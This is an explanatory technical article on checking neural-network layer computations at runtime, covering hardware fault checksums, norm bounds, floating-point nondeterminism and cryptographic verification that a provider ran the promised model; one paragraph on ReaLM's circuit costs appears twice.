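# Validating the transitions between neural network layers at runtime

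## What passes between layers, and three meanings of a valid transition

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. The network does this in steps called layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. Validating the transitions between layers at runtime means checking these steps while the network is in use, on the inputs it receives from people and sensors. A runtime monitor is a program that makes these checks and raises an alarm when one fails.

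Engineers have several unrelated reasons to check the transitions between layers at runtime. Chips make arithmetic errors, networks receive inputs unlike anything in their training data, and a company that sells access to a large model may secretly run a smaller one. No single check detects all of these problems, partly because people mean different things when they call a transition valid.

### Layers, weights and activations

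Mathematically, a layer is a function from one vector (an ordered list of numbers) to another. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, write the layers as functions g₁, g₂ and so on, and the network as their composition. For an input x and L layers:

f(x) = g_L( … g₂(g₁(x)) … )

A layer's activations are the list of numbers it outputs for one input, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer transition is the step in which a layer turns the previous layer's activations into its own. The word "transition" fits an established way of modelling networks. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as a transition system, a machine that moves from one state to the next in discrete steps.

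Most of a transition is multiplication and addition. Neuron i has a weight w for every neuron j in the previous layer, and a constant b, its bias. Kolárik and colleagues give the standard formulas:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ + bᵢ  and  aᵢ = σ(zᵢ)

Here the aⱼ are the previous layer's activations. Computing all the sums zᵢ at once is a matrix multiplication, with one row of weights per neuron. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The function σ is nonlinear, and without it a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active if its sum is above zero and inactive otherwise.

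A network with two layers, two neurons in each and no biases is small enough to work through by hand. Take the input (2, 1). The first weight matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), so the first layer computes

1·2 + (−1)·1 = 1  and  2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged because neither is negative, so the first layer's activations are (1, 5). The second matrix has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which gives 1 + 5 = 6 and −1 + 5 = 4. ReLU again changes nothing, so the output is (6, 4).

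### The transformer block

Language models use a more elaborate unit, the transformer block, and stack dozens of them. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, has 32. The model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. Each block has two main parts. The attention part combines information across tokens. For each token, it compares that token's vector with those of the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted average. The feed-forward part works on each token separately and resembles the two-layer network above, though most current models use a smoother curve than ReLU. A normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, usually precedes each part.

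Neither part replaces the vector that it reads. Each adds its output to it:

h = x + attention(norm(x))  and  y = h + feed-forward(norm(h))

This running sum through the blocks is called the residual stream. An error that enters it in one block therefore stays there unless something later happens to cancel it. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, trace how such an error can spread through the rest of its block, cross later blocks and change the token that the model picks. That token is then input for the next one, so the rest of the answer may drift as well. The model also stores data about earlier tokens in memory (the key-value cache) and reuses it at every step, which gives an error another way to reach later tokens.

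"Layer" can mean a whole block, the attention part alone, or one matrix multiplication inside the block. The fault-injection tool that Huang and colleagues built lets its user choose any of these. Anyone who claims to have checked every layer therefore needs to state which unit they mean.

### Execution, resemblance and property

A transition is valid in the sense of execution if the layer computed what the network's weights specify. For the small network and the input (2, 1), the only valid result of the first layer is (1, 5). An execution check does not assess whether that result is sensible. It can repeat the calculation or use a shortcut such as a checksum, a sum computed in two ways.

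In the resemblance sense, a transition is valid if the layer's activations look like those it produced on the training data. For example, if the first neuron always stayed between 0 and 3 in training and the second between 2 and 8, a resemblance check can test whether new activations fall inside those ranges.

In the third sense, a transition is valid if the activations have a property that people have specified. The property may be a limit that engineers chose, a bound that they proved in advance, or the absence of a harmful topic, which a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) tries to detect. Some properties hold for every input. In the small network, ReLU prevents the first layer's activations, a and b, from being negative, so the second layer's first output, a + b, can never be smaller than its second, which is b − a or zero. Other properties can fail even when the network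 runs correctly, such as an engineers' requirement that b never exceed 6.

With these ranges and this limit, the first layer's transition can pass any two of the checks and fail the remaining one:

| Case | Input | Activations | Execution | Resemblance | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound run | (2, 1) | (1, 5) | pass | pass | pass |
| One bit flips in the result | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | fail | pass | pass |
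| Unfamiliar input | (2, −3) | (5, 1) | pass | fail | pass |
| Activation above the limit | (3, 1) | (2, 7) | pass | pass | fail |

A single flipped bit can turn 5 into 4 in the binary formats that computers use. The result, (1, 4), is wrong even though it looks ordinary and respects the limit. In the last row, the activations break the engineers' limit, but the arithmetic is right and the activations are familiar because training never enforced that limit.

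### What can go wrong

Hardware errors concern execution. The troublesome kind is silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without signalling an error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with harmless faults, faults the hardware repairs, and faults it flags but cannot repair. Errors can also change a stored weight instead of a computed result. If the weight 2 in the first matrix flips to 3, the first layer returns (1, 7). The transition is invalid even though the multiplication is correct, because validity is judged against the specified weights, not the ones in memory.

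Software can also cause execution errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one in its Claude models, which computed next-token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, while a compiler had moved some operations to 32 bits. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token disagreed, and the software sometimes dropped that token. A rewrite meant to fix this exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate sorting routine that returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Both errors arose after the last layer, where the software chooses a token, but compilers also produce the code for the layers.

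A provider who runs a different model also violates execution, if "as specified" means the model the customer is paying for. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list the possible substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a model of another family, a fine-tuned variant, or a quantized copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing time. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with providers who send only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model. Every transition may still be correct under the substitute's weights. If a provider of the small network had replaced the row (2, 1) with (2, 0), the customer's input would have produced (1, 4), the same result as the flipped bit, so the activations alone are not enough to tell fraud from accident.

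An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not contain. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a scooter that a network classifies as a car. The resemblance meaning of validity applies here, assuming that strange inputs produce strange activations. The execution meaning does not, because the network carries out its computation correctly on an input that its weights were not trained to handle.

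Adversarial inputs have been altered on purpose to make the network fail, often by changes too small for a person to notice. They also leave the execution intact. Whether they disturb resemblance depends on the attack, and an attacker who knows the monitor can try to keep the activations looking normal. The property meaning also applies, since engineers may be able to prove that no change below a certain size can push an activation past a bound.

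A network can also give a wrong answer to an ordinary input. Cheng and colleagues trained one network to read handwritten digits and another to recognise German traffic signs. On validation images of the same kind as the training images, the networks misclassified 1.19% and 3.27% respectively. No hardware failed, so an execution check would not catch these mistakes. A resemblance check may catch some of them when the image is slightly unusual, and a property check may do so if someone can state a condition that the mistake breaks. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, stress that an unfamiliar input is different from a wrong prediction, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.

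### Why two honest runs can differ

An execution check is not simple to state, because a correct computation doesn't always give the same digits on real hardware. Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a three-digit decimal format, which stores 1230 + 23.4 as 1250 instead of 1253.4.

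Such rounding makes the order of addition matter. If we add 4 to 1000 three times, each sum of 1004 rounds back to 1000, so the total stays at 1000. If we add the three 4s first, the total is 1012, which rounds to 1010. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in the formats that networks use. Summing 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order changes the last bits of the result in both FP32, a 32-bit format, and BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. BF16 is much coarser than FP32 and stores 1.00012 as 1.

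A matrix multiplication in a large model adds up thousands of products for each activation, and the order of addition varies between honest runs. One cause is that graphics processors (GPUs) of different generations use different programs for the same multiplication. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran identical inputs through three NVIDIA GPU models using standard 32-bit routines. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Rounding in BF16 is about four orders of magnitude larger. The differences disappeared when they made the order of addition depend only on the matrices' shapes and avoided the GPUs' specialised matrix units, whose internal rounding varies by generation.

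Other customers' requests are another cause, because servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues instead attribute the differences to the unpredictable order in which parallel threads finish. Thinking Machines Lab disputes that, and its evidence is persuasive for ordinary serving. It repeated the same multiplication a thousand times on one GPU and got identical bits every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the random seed controls sampling, the deliberate random choice among likely tokens, but does not affect the rounding.

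Small numerical differences can change a model's output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged at that token. An execution check can therefore either fix the order of every operation and require identical bits, or accept any result within a tolerance, which lets smaller errors pass.

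### Testing before deployment, monitoring at runtime, and counting alarms

Testing before deployment checks how a network behaves on inputs that its developers have collected or, with formal proof, on every input within a stated region, while runtime monitoring checks the input that has just arrived. Testing cannot fully replace monitoring because, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes, training data may not cover the space of possible inputs. The machines that run the network also change after testing. Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups missed the errors that users were reporting. The company then decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, though these assess answers rather than individual layers.

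A monitor's performance is described by its detection rate, the share of real faults or errors on which it raises an alarm, and its false-positive rate, the share of sound cases on which it raises one. Suppose a network handles 10,000 inputs and something goes wrong on 100 of them. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% raises 90 correct alarms on those 100 inputs and 198 false alarms on the other 9,900, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false. If faults are rarer and both rates stay the same, an even larger share of the alarms is false.

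Both rates depend on what counts as a fault. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm on 50 unfamiliar images, 40 of which the network classified correctly. None of those alarms is false if a fault means an unfamiliar input, but 40 are false if it means a wrong answer. The rates also depend on the unit of counting. *API-TAIL* defines its rates for a whole batch of requests to one provider, so its false-alarm rate is the chance of accusing an honest provider, not of rejecting a single sound answer.

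## Checking the arithmetic of each layer for hardware errors

The most direct execution check is to compute every layer twice, preferably on two chips, and compare the results. This catches almost any hardware error but doubles the computation needed to run the network. Engineers who design fault-tolerant computers argue that full duplication is unnecessary. Most of a layer's work is matrix multiplication, and a correct matrix multiplication satisfies simple identities that a program can test with much less computation than repeating it.

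In a transformer, these multiplications produce the queries and keys that attention compares, the values that it averages, the output of the feed-forward part, and the final score for each possible token. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues note in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) that these multiplications make up most of the computation. The error-correcting codes in computer memory do not protect the multiplications, because they guard stored numbers, not the circuits that multiply and add.

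### How often chips compute wrong results

The public figures on silent data corruption in large models come from training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a data storage paper that also cites Meta's figures, gives a total of 419 unexpected interruptions in those 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, so silent corruption would account for about 1.4% of them. It also gives the share of affected machines in Meta's fleet as about one in 1,000.

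Six events in 54 days on that many GPUs is one per 400 years of GPU time. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would have one event every 50 years, and a company running 100,000 GPUs would have one every day or two. The true rate is probably higher, because Meta could count only the errors that someone noticed and traced.

The errors are also concentrated on defective machines. Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in each pair trained the same model with every operation in a fixed order, so any difference between their results was a hardware error. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the attention part's outputs were wrong. On another, the share was below one in ten billion, and three made no errors in that experiment. The errors often came in bursts.

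When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the training loss (the measure of prediction error that developers watch) stayed almost identical on healthy and defective machines, even though the models' weights drifted apart. Most models they fine-tuned on defective machines performed normally, but one had a burst of errors near the end of training and finished with zero accuracy on a question-answering test. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites a warning from ByteDance that a single corrupted gradient, the correction computed from a batch of training data, can contaminate the update on every machine.

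### A sum computed in two ways

Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced the standard check in 1984 under the name algorithm-based fault tolerance. It relies on the fact that a finite sum does not depend on the order of addition. For a layer with weights wᵢⱼ, inputs aⱼ and results zᵢ (before any bias or ReLU):

Σᵢ zᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ) aⱼ

The left side adds up the layer's results. The right side adds up each column of the weight matrix, multiplies each sum by the matching input, and adds the products. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, computing the results takes nearly 17 million multiplications, while the right side takes 4,096 once the program has the column sums.

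In the small network from the previous section, the first weight matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), so its column sums are (3, 0). Multiplying them by the input (2, 1) gives 3·2 + 0·1 = 6, which matches the sum of the results, 1 + 5. If a fault turns the 5 into a 7, the results add up to 8 and the check fails.

The check can also detect a weight that has changed in memory, if the column sums come from an intact copy of the weights. When the weight 2 flips to 3, the layer returns (1, 7), whose sum is 8 instead of the expected 6. A program that recomputes the column sums from the damaged weights gets (4, 0), which gives an expected sum of 8, so it misses the error.

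The check misses errors that cancel out. For example, the results 0 and 6 are both wrong but still add up to 6. A single fault can produce such a pair, as when the circuit reads the second input as 3 instead of 1 and the results are −1 and 7. Multiplying each result by a random number before adding would expose nearly all such pairs. Huang and Abraham's full scheme sums a matrix product along both its rows and its columns, so it can also locate a single error, which lies where the row and column with mismatched sums cross.

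### Rounding and the choice of a tolerance

The two sides of the identity are equal only in exact arithmetic. A computer adds the products in a different order on each side, so rounding makes the totals differ slightly even when the chip has no fault. The check therefore reports an error only when the difference exceeds a tolerance, and any error that changes the sum by less than the tolerance goes undetected.

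Engineers have traditionally based the tolerance on a proven limit on rounding error. The limit depends on K, the number of products in each sum, and u, the relative precision of the number format. Its proof requires K times u to be at most 0.01. For K = 4,096, a common width in language models, Ma and colleagues calculate that K times u is about 0.0005 in FP32 but about 32 in BF16. The proof therefore does not cover BF16, and when they used the limit anyway, the check raised false alarms on healthy machines.

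Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured the rounding differences instead, using 20,000 multiplications of random 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in BF16 on one NVIDIA T4 GPU. Each row of each result had its own checksum, and Khosla recorded the gap between the two sums relative to the total size of the products. Khosla then fitted a statistical model to the largest of these 80 million gaps and got a tolerance of about three millionths, at which a healthy chip should raise one false alarm per million multiplications. The tolerance is extrapolated, because 20,000 multiplications are too few to observe such a rare event.

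A language model with 32 blocks and seven weight multiplications per block performs 224 weight multiplications for each token it generates. At a false-alarm rate of one in a million multiplications, it would raise a false alarm about once every 4,500 tokens. That is acceptable if an alarm only makes the chip repeat one multiplication, but not if it takes a machine out of service.

Khosla then flipped bits in the results. A BF16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and seven mantissa bits that hold its digits. The shares of faults that the check detected, with 200 trials for each entry, were:

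| Flipped bits | One flip | Four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper exponent | 83% | 100% |
| Lower exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper mantissa | 5% | 12% |
| Lower mantissa | 0% | 0% |

Before collecting any data, Khosla set a target of detecting 90% of single exponent flips. The check detected 76%. Many of the misses probably come from flips that shrink a number almost to zero, because these change the sum by no more than the number itself. Flips in the lower mantissa bits change a number by only 0.4 to 3%, which is too little to distinguish from the rounding error of the other 4,095 results in the row. A smaller tolerance would catch some of these errors but also raise more false alarms.

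The check caught between 73% and 81% of single sign flips for values of K from 512 to 8,192, with no trend, although Khosla had expected longer sums to hide errors better. The design of the checksum mattered much more. An earlier version added all 4,096 row sums into one number and caught none of the sign and mantissa flips in 1,800 trials. Some exponent flips produced non-finite results, the most obvious errors, but a bug in the analysis code's comparison with the tolerance kept them from being counted as detected.

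The percentages apply to random matrices on one GPU model and to faults in the finished result, so they may not carry over to real activations. Other ways to set a tolerance at low precision include V-ABFT, a 2026 method that Altenbernd and colleagues use as their reference. It computes the tolerance from the mean, minimum and maximum of each row, and it produced no false alarms in their fault-free runs.

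### Checksums on defective machines

Real defects may not look like random bit flips. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates for three million simulator-hours to find out how its faults affect results. Their fault model includes flips of several bits at once and wrong results that line up with the groups of threads a GPU runs together. A test that flips one random bit of a BF16 number hits the exponent, where errors are easiest to catch, half the time.

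Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their 15 defective machines, using FP32 so that the traditional tolerance applied. The check raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the others. They suggest that most errors were too small to exceed the tolerance, or arose outside the multiplications. The check may also have slowed the chips enough to suppress the faults, since some defects appear only under heavy load.

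Khosla overstates this result by describing it as a failure on 14 of 15 machines. Six of the 15 had made no errors in the forward computation (the part of training that also occurs in ordinary use) during the earlier BF16 comparison. Ma and colleagues report how often the check raised alarms in FP32 but not how many errors occurred during that run, so nobody can calculate a detection rate. Still, this is the only one of these tests run on hardware known to be faulty, and it does not support the higher detection rates measured with injected faults. Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputation may be the most reliable method, and they propose using a spare machine to repeat the work of a different machine at every training step.

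### Bounding each result

A cheaper check uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Each result of a matrix multiplication combines a row of weights w with an input a, and geometry gives

w·a = ‖w‖ ‖a‖ cos θ

where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and θ is the angle between w and a. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the result can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖a‖. A larger number must be an error. Altenbernd and colleagues simplify this further by multiplying the longest weight vector by the longest input in the batch, which gives one limit for the whole multiplication.

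In the small network, the longest row is (2, 1), with length √5. The input (2, 1) has the same length, so no result can exceed √5·√5 = 5. The checksum and this bound miss different errors:

| Results before ReLU | Checksum (sum must be 6) | Norm bound (at most 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5), correct | pass | pass |
| (1, 7) | alarm | alarm |
| (0, 6) | pass | alarm |
| (3, 5) | alarm | pass |
| (2, 4) | pass | pass |

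The bound looks much too loose for large layers. It is exact only when the weights and the input point in the same direction, as they do here, and vectors with thousands of entries are rarely even close to aligned.

Altenbernd and colleagues tested how much this matters in four ordinary ("dense") language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They protected every linear layer, first with V-ABFT checksums and then with norm bounds, and had the models answer 1,000 mathematical word problems and 1,000 reading-comprehension questions in BF16. In each run, they flipped the same bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 results of one randomly chosen layer, all within one 64 × 64 tile. They then compared the model's answer, token by token, with the answer from a fault-free run.

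Most of the faults did not change the answer. Across the four models, the norm bound retained on average 99% of the checksum's ability to detect faults, and neither check raised a false alarm. Both checks missed some faults that changed the answer, including flips in the low mantissa bits, so the 99% is not a share of all faults. The two checks' similar performance makes sense if exponent flips account for most detections. A flip that multiplies a number by thousands exceeds even a loose limit, and a tight tolerance catches few additional flips that barely change the number. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that V-ABFT's tolerances may be about as loose as the bound in these layers.

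The result was different for mixture-of-experts models. Each block of these models contains several alternative feed-forward parts (experts) and a small layer, the router, that picks some of them for each token. On the router of Mixtral-8x7B, the bound retained only 55% of the checksum's ability. The router produces eight scores, and a small error can change which score is highest and send the token to the wrong expert. V-ABFT may also set a tighter tolerance when it adds up only eight results, whereas the norm bound does not tighten.

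### Cost and batch size

Checksums slowed the models by about 6 to 13% in the same study, averaged over batches of 1 to 64 requests. The norm bound slowed them by less than 5%, and hardly at all for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the tolerance or the limit, which Altenbernd and colleagues measured separately in unoptimised code. There the norm bound took about a third as long as V-ABFT, or 4 to 15% as long if the program computed the lengths of the weight vectors in advance. The total slowdown from either method could therefore be different in an optimised system.

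Checksums add proportionally less computation to larger batches because part of their work does not grow with the batch. The version that Altenbernd and colleagues describe can add up the inputs of all tokens in the batch and send the total through the layer as one extra token, whose output must equal the sum of the other outputs. With 64 tokens, this check adds 1/64 to the arithmetic, but with a single token it repeats the whole multiplication. Khosla's version follows the same pattern. For M tokens, K inputs and N outputs, the check takes on the order of MK + KN operations and the layer takes MKN, a ratio of 1/N + 1/M. The KN operations compute the sums of the weights, so a program that stores those sums can avoid most of this work.

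Small batches do not double the running time in practice. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud* that a model generating tokens one at a time spends most of its time loading weights from memory, which leaves the chip's arithmetic units partly idle. Extra arithmetic on weights already loaded therefore takes little time. At a batch size of 64, the measured overhead of checksums came close to that of norm bounds.

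Engineers could reduce the overhead further by checking only selected layers, since a defective chip is likely to make errors in more than one layer.

### Attention, nonlinear steps and stored values

The identities hold for multiplication and addition but not for the nonlinear steps between them. If a fault makes the small network's results −1 and 7, ReLU turns them into 0 and 7, and the sum changes from 6 to 7. A checksum therefore has to stop before ReLU, a normalisation step or softmax (the function that turns attention's comparisons into weights that add up to one) and start again afterwards, so it cannot detect an error in those steps.

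Most systems compute attention with programs such as FlashAttention, which fuse two matrix multiplications and the softmax between them into a single operation and never write out the intermediate results. Altenbernd and colleagues left these multiplications unprotected because neither check can be applied directly to the fused operation.

*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes a checksum that runs inside the fused attention operation. For each token, attention outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so the sum of the output's entries must equal the same weighted average of the value vectors' sums. Suppose the value vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 4), with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The output is (2.5, 3.5), whose entries add up to 6. The value vectors' sums are 3 and 7, and their weighted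 average, 0.25·3 + 0.75·7, is also 6. The hardware needs only one extra entry in each value vector to hold its sum.

Titopoulos and colleagues designed a circuit for this check and simulated 10,000 faults for each of four models, flipping one random bit in the circuit's registers each time. The check detected 96.9 to 98.9% of the faults. Another 0.6 to 2.7% struck the checking circuit and raised an alarm about a correct output. The check missed the remaining 0.3 to 0.5%, partly because they produced invalid numbers, which Khosla's comparison had also mishandled. The check increased the circuit's area by 4.6% and its power consumption by 1.5% on average.

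The identity tests the averaging but not the weights. If an error changes the weights in the example to 0.5 and 0.5, the output becomes (2, 3) and both sums fall to 5, so they still match. The reported detection rates are hard to reconcile with this limitation, because some of the simulated faults struck the stored queries, which the hardware uses to compute the weights. An independent replication would help resolve the discrepancy.

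Recomputation can cover part of this gap. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a training monitor that recomputes the path leading to the queries and keys and adds a guard on the residual stream. The monitor detected every fault injected directly into the parts it recomputes. Across all locations, it detected 41–43% of faults that corrupted 10 numbers and 78–86% of those that corrupted 100,000. Faults in the attention scores and weights, which it did not recompute, made up 29% of those it missed. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps.

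If a wrong key or value enters the key-value cache, the checksums of later multiplications that use it still match, because the arithmetic on that input is correct. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched the cache off, so that the model recomputed its keys and values for every token, fewer undetected faults changed the answer. Running without a cache is far too slow for normal use, so an operator would need to check the cache's contents separately.

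### Tolerating harmless errors

Most faults do not change the answer, so some engineers argue that a check should respond only to errors that matter. *ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for chips that run at reduced voltage, which saves energy but causes more timing errors. Repeating every faulty multiplication would use up much of the energy saved.

They first injected errors into two language models to learn which errors do damage. Multiplications that feed a normalisation step were the most sensitive, because a single large error there distorts the mean or spread used to rescale the entire vector. Other multiplications tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors did harm. Errors were more harmful while the model was reading the prompt than while it was generating the answer, because they spread through the cached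 keys and values that every later token uses.

ReaLM's circuit compares checksums column by column and adds up the differences. It uses the total to calculate the smallest error that matters, counts the columns whose error exceeds it, and repeats the multiplication if the count passes a limit. Xie and colleagues fitted these settings to allow a loss of 0.5 percentage points in accuracy or an increase of 0.3 in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. The chip multiplies whole numbers, so the checksums are exact and the tolerance exists only to avoid repeating multiplications unnecessarily.

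One simulation ran a single multiplication of a 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.72 volts instead of 0.9. The resulting errors raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with ReaLM's circuit. The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power consumption. Compared with earlier methods, it saved 23% of the energy for that multiplication and up to 36% for others, but only 2 to 3% for the sensitive ones that feed a normalisation step.

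The circuit added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power consumption. Compared with earlier methods, it saved 23% of the energy for that multiplication and up to 36% for others, but only 2 to 3% for the sensitive ones that feed a normalisation step.

This approach relaxes the requirement that a valid transition be computed exactly as specified. A multiplication that passes the check may still contain errors, and the settings limit only their average effect on a benchmark, not their effect on any particular answer. That may be acceptable for a chatbot on a low-power chip, but not for a customer who wants evidence that the specified computation took place. The circuit also does not cover requests processed one at a time, because such chips usually handle them in separate units.

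### Software faults outside the multiplications

A checksum can expose a software error inside a matrix multiplication, since the error would escape detection only if the faulty program happened to produce the right sum. But many software faults occur outside matrix multiplications. The three bugs that Anthropic described in September 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks, and at least two of them could have left every matrix multiplication correct.

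One was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. Those servers could have done every multiplication correctly and still given worse answers, because they were configured for a different kind of request.

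Another was the faulty sorting routine that sometimes dropped the most probable token. It acted on the scores after the last multiplication, and those scores were correct, so checksums on every layer would have passed. Repeating the calculation with the same software might not have helped either, because the routine could make the same mistake again. The fault was also hard to reproduce, because it depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround in August.

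The remaining bug made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic traced it to a misconfigured performance optimisation that gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been unlikely. It did not name the operation that went wrong, so it is unclear whether a checksum would have caught the bug. The company reversed the change and added tests that look for unexpected characters in the output. For the sorting fault, it switched to an exact but slightly slower routine.

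## Proving to an outsider that every layer was run

A provider can run checksums on its own servers, but its customers see only the answer, and a cheaper model can write a convincing one. Outside evaluators who test a model for safety also need to know that the public gets the same model, and regulators may want to permit only approved ones. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the evaluators' and regulators' checks among the uses that Anthropic proposes for FlashProve, a prototype released on 2 November 2026 that attaches a cryptographic proof to a model's reply.

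Checking a provider from outside is harder than checking a chip. The provider may be cheating on purpose, so the customer cannot assume that errors are random. The weights are also often secret, so the customer cannot repeat any of the arithmetic.

### Freivalds' test

A plain checksum is useless against a deliberate cheat. For the small network's input (2, 1), a provider can return (2, 4) instead of (1, 5), since both add up to 6. Rūsiņš Freivalds published the remedy in 1977, which is to multiply each result by a random number before adding. For weights wᵢⱼ, inputs aⱼ, claimed results zᵢ and random numbers rᵢ, the checker tests whether

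Σᵢ rᵢ zᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ rᵢ wᵢⱼ) aⱼ

With random numbers (1, 3), the left side is 1·1 + 3·5 = 16. The weighted column sums on the right are 1·1 + 3·2 = 7 and 1·(−1) + 3·1 = 2, which give 7·2 + 2·1 = 16. The false result (2, 4) gives 1·2 + 3·4 = 14 instead of 16, so it fails the test.

The false result differs from the true one by (1, −1), so it passes only if the two random numbers are equal. In general, once the other random numbers are fixed, at most one value of the last one can cancel a given error. If the checker draws each number from N equally likely values, a wrong result therefore passes with probability at most 1/N. With only zeros and ones, that bound is one half, and 20 repetitions reduce it to less than one in a million. With 31-bit numbers, the bound is about one in two billion after a single test.

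This bound holds for any error the provider chooses, but only if the provider did not know the random numbers in advance. A provider that knew they were (1, 3) could return (4, 4), which also gives 16. The bound also requires exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers the checker needs a tolerance again, which is one reason most cryptographic systems convert the network to integers.

For a single input, computing the weighted column sums takes as many multiplications as the layer itself. Slalom, a 2019 system by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, avoided this work at runtime by computing the sums in advance and keeping them secret. A protected area of a processor ran the network's nonlinear steps, sent the matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics processor, and checked the results. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that the secret sums leak over repeated queries,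 so the checker cannot reuse them indefinitely. SafetyNets, a 2017 system by Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg, checked each layer with sumcheck, a relative of Freivalds' test. It worked only for networks made of additions and multiplications, with squaring in place of ReLU.

Maverick extends the idea to large language models with public weights. The server runs the model and sends the customer the result of every matrix multiplication. The customer's computer tests these results and redoes the nonlinear steps, which take less computation. To save work, it sets most of the test's random numbers to zero. Testing only t of m results would miss a single wrong one with probability 1 − t/m, so the computer applies the test to an error-correcting encoding of the results, which spreads one wrong number over many positions. A laptop without a graphics card obtained 7 to 15 checked tokens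 per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, a model it could not have run itself. The method needs heavy network traffic (the experiment used a one-gigabit-per-second connection). It also needs public weights, which rules out most commercial models.

### Commitments

A provider can keep its weights secret and still publish a commitment to them, a short fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later. The usual construction is a Merkle tree, which is built with a hash function. The function turns any data into a number of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256), and nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same number.

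To commit to four activations, the provider hashes each one. It then hashes the first two hashes together, does the same with the last two, and hashes the two results into a single number, the root, which serves as the commitment. To open the third activation, the provider reveals it along with the fourth activation's hash and the combined hash of the first pair, and anyone can recompute the root from these. For 4,096 activations, an opening needs 12 hashes, or 384 bytes.

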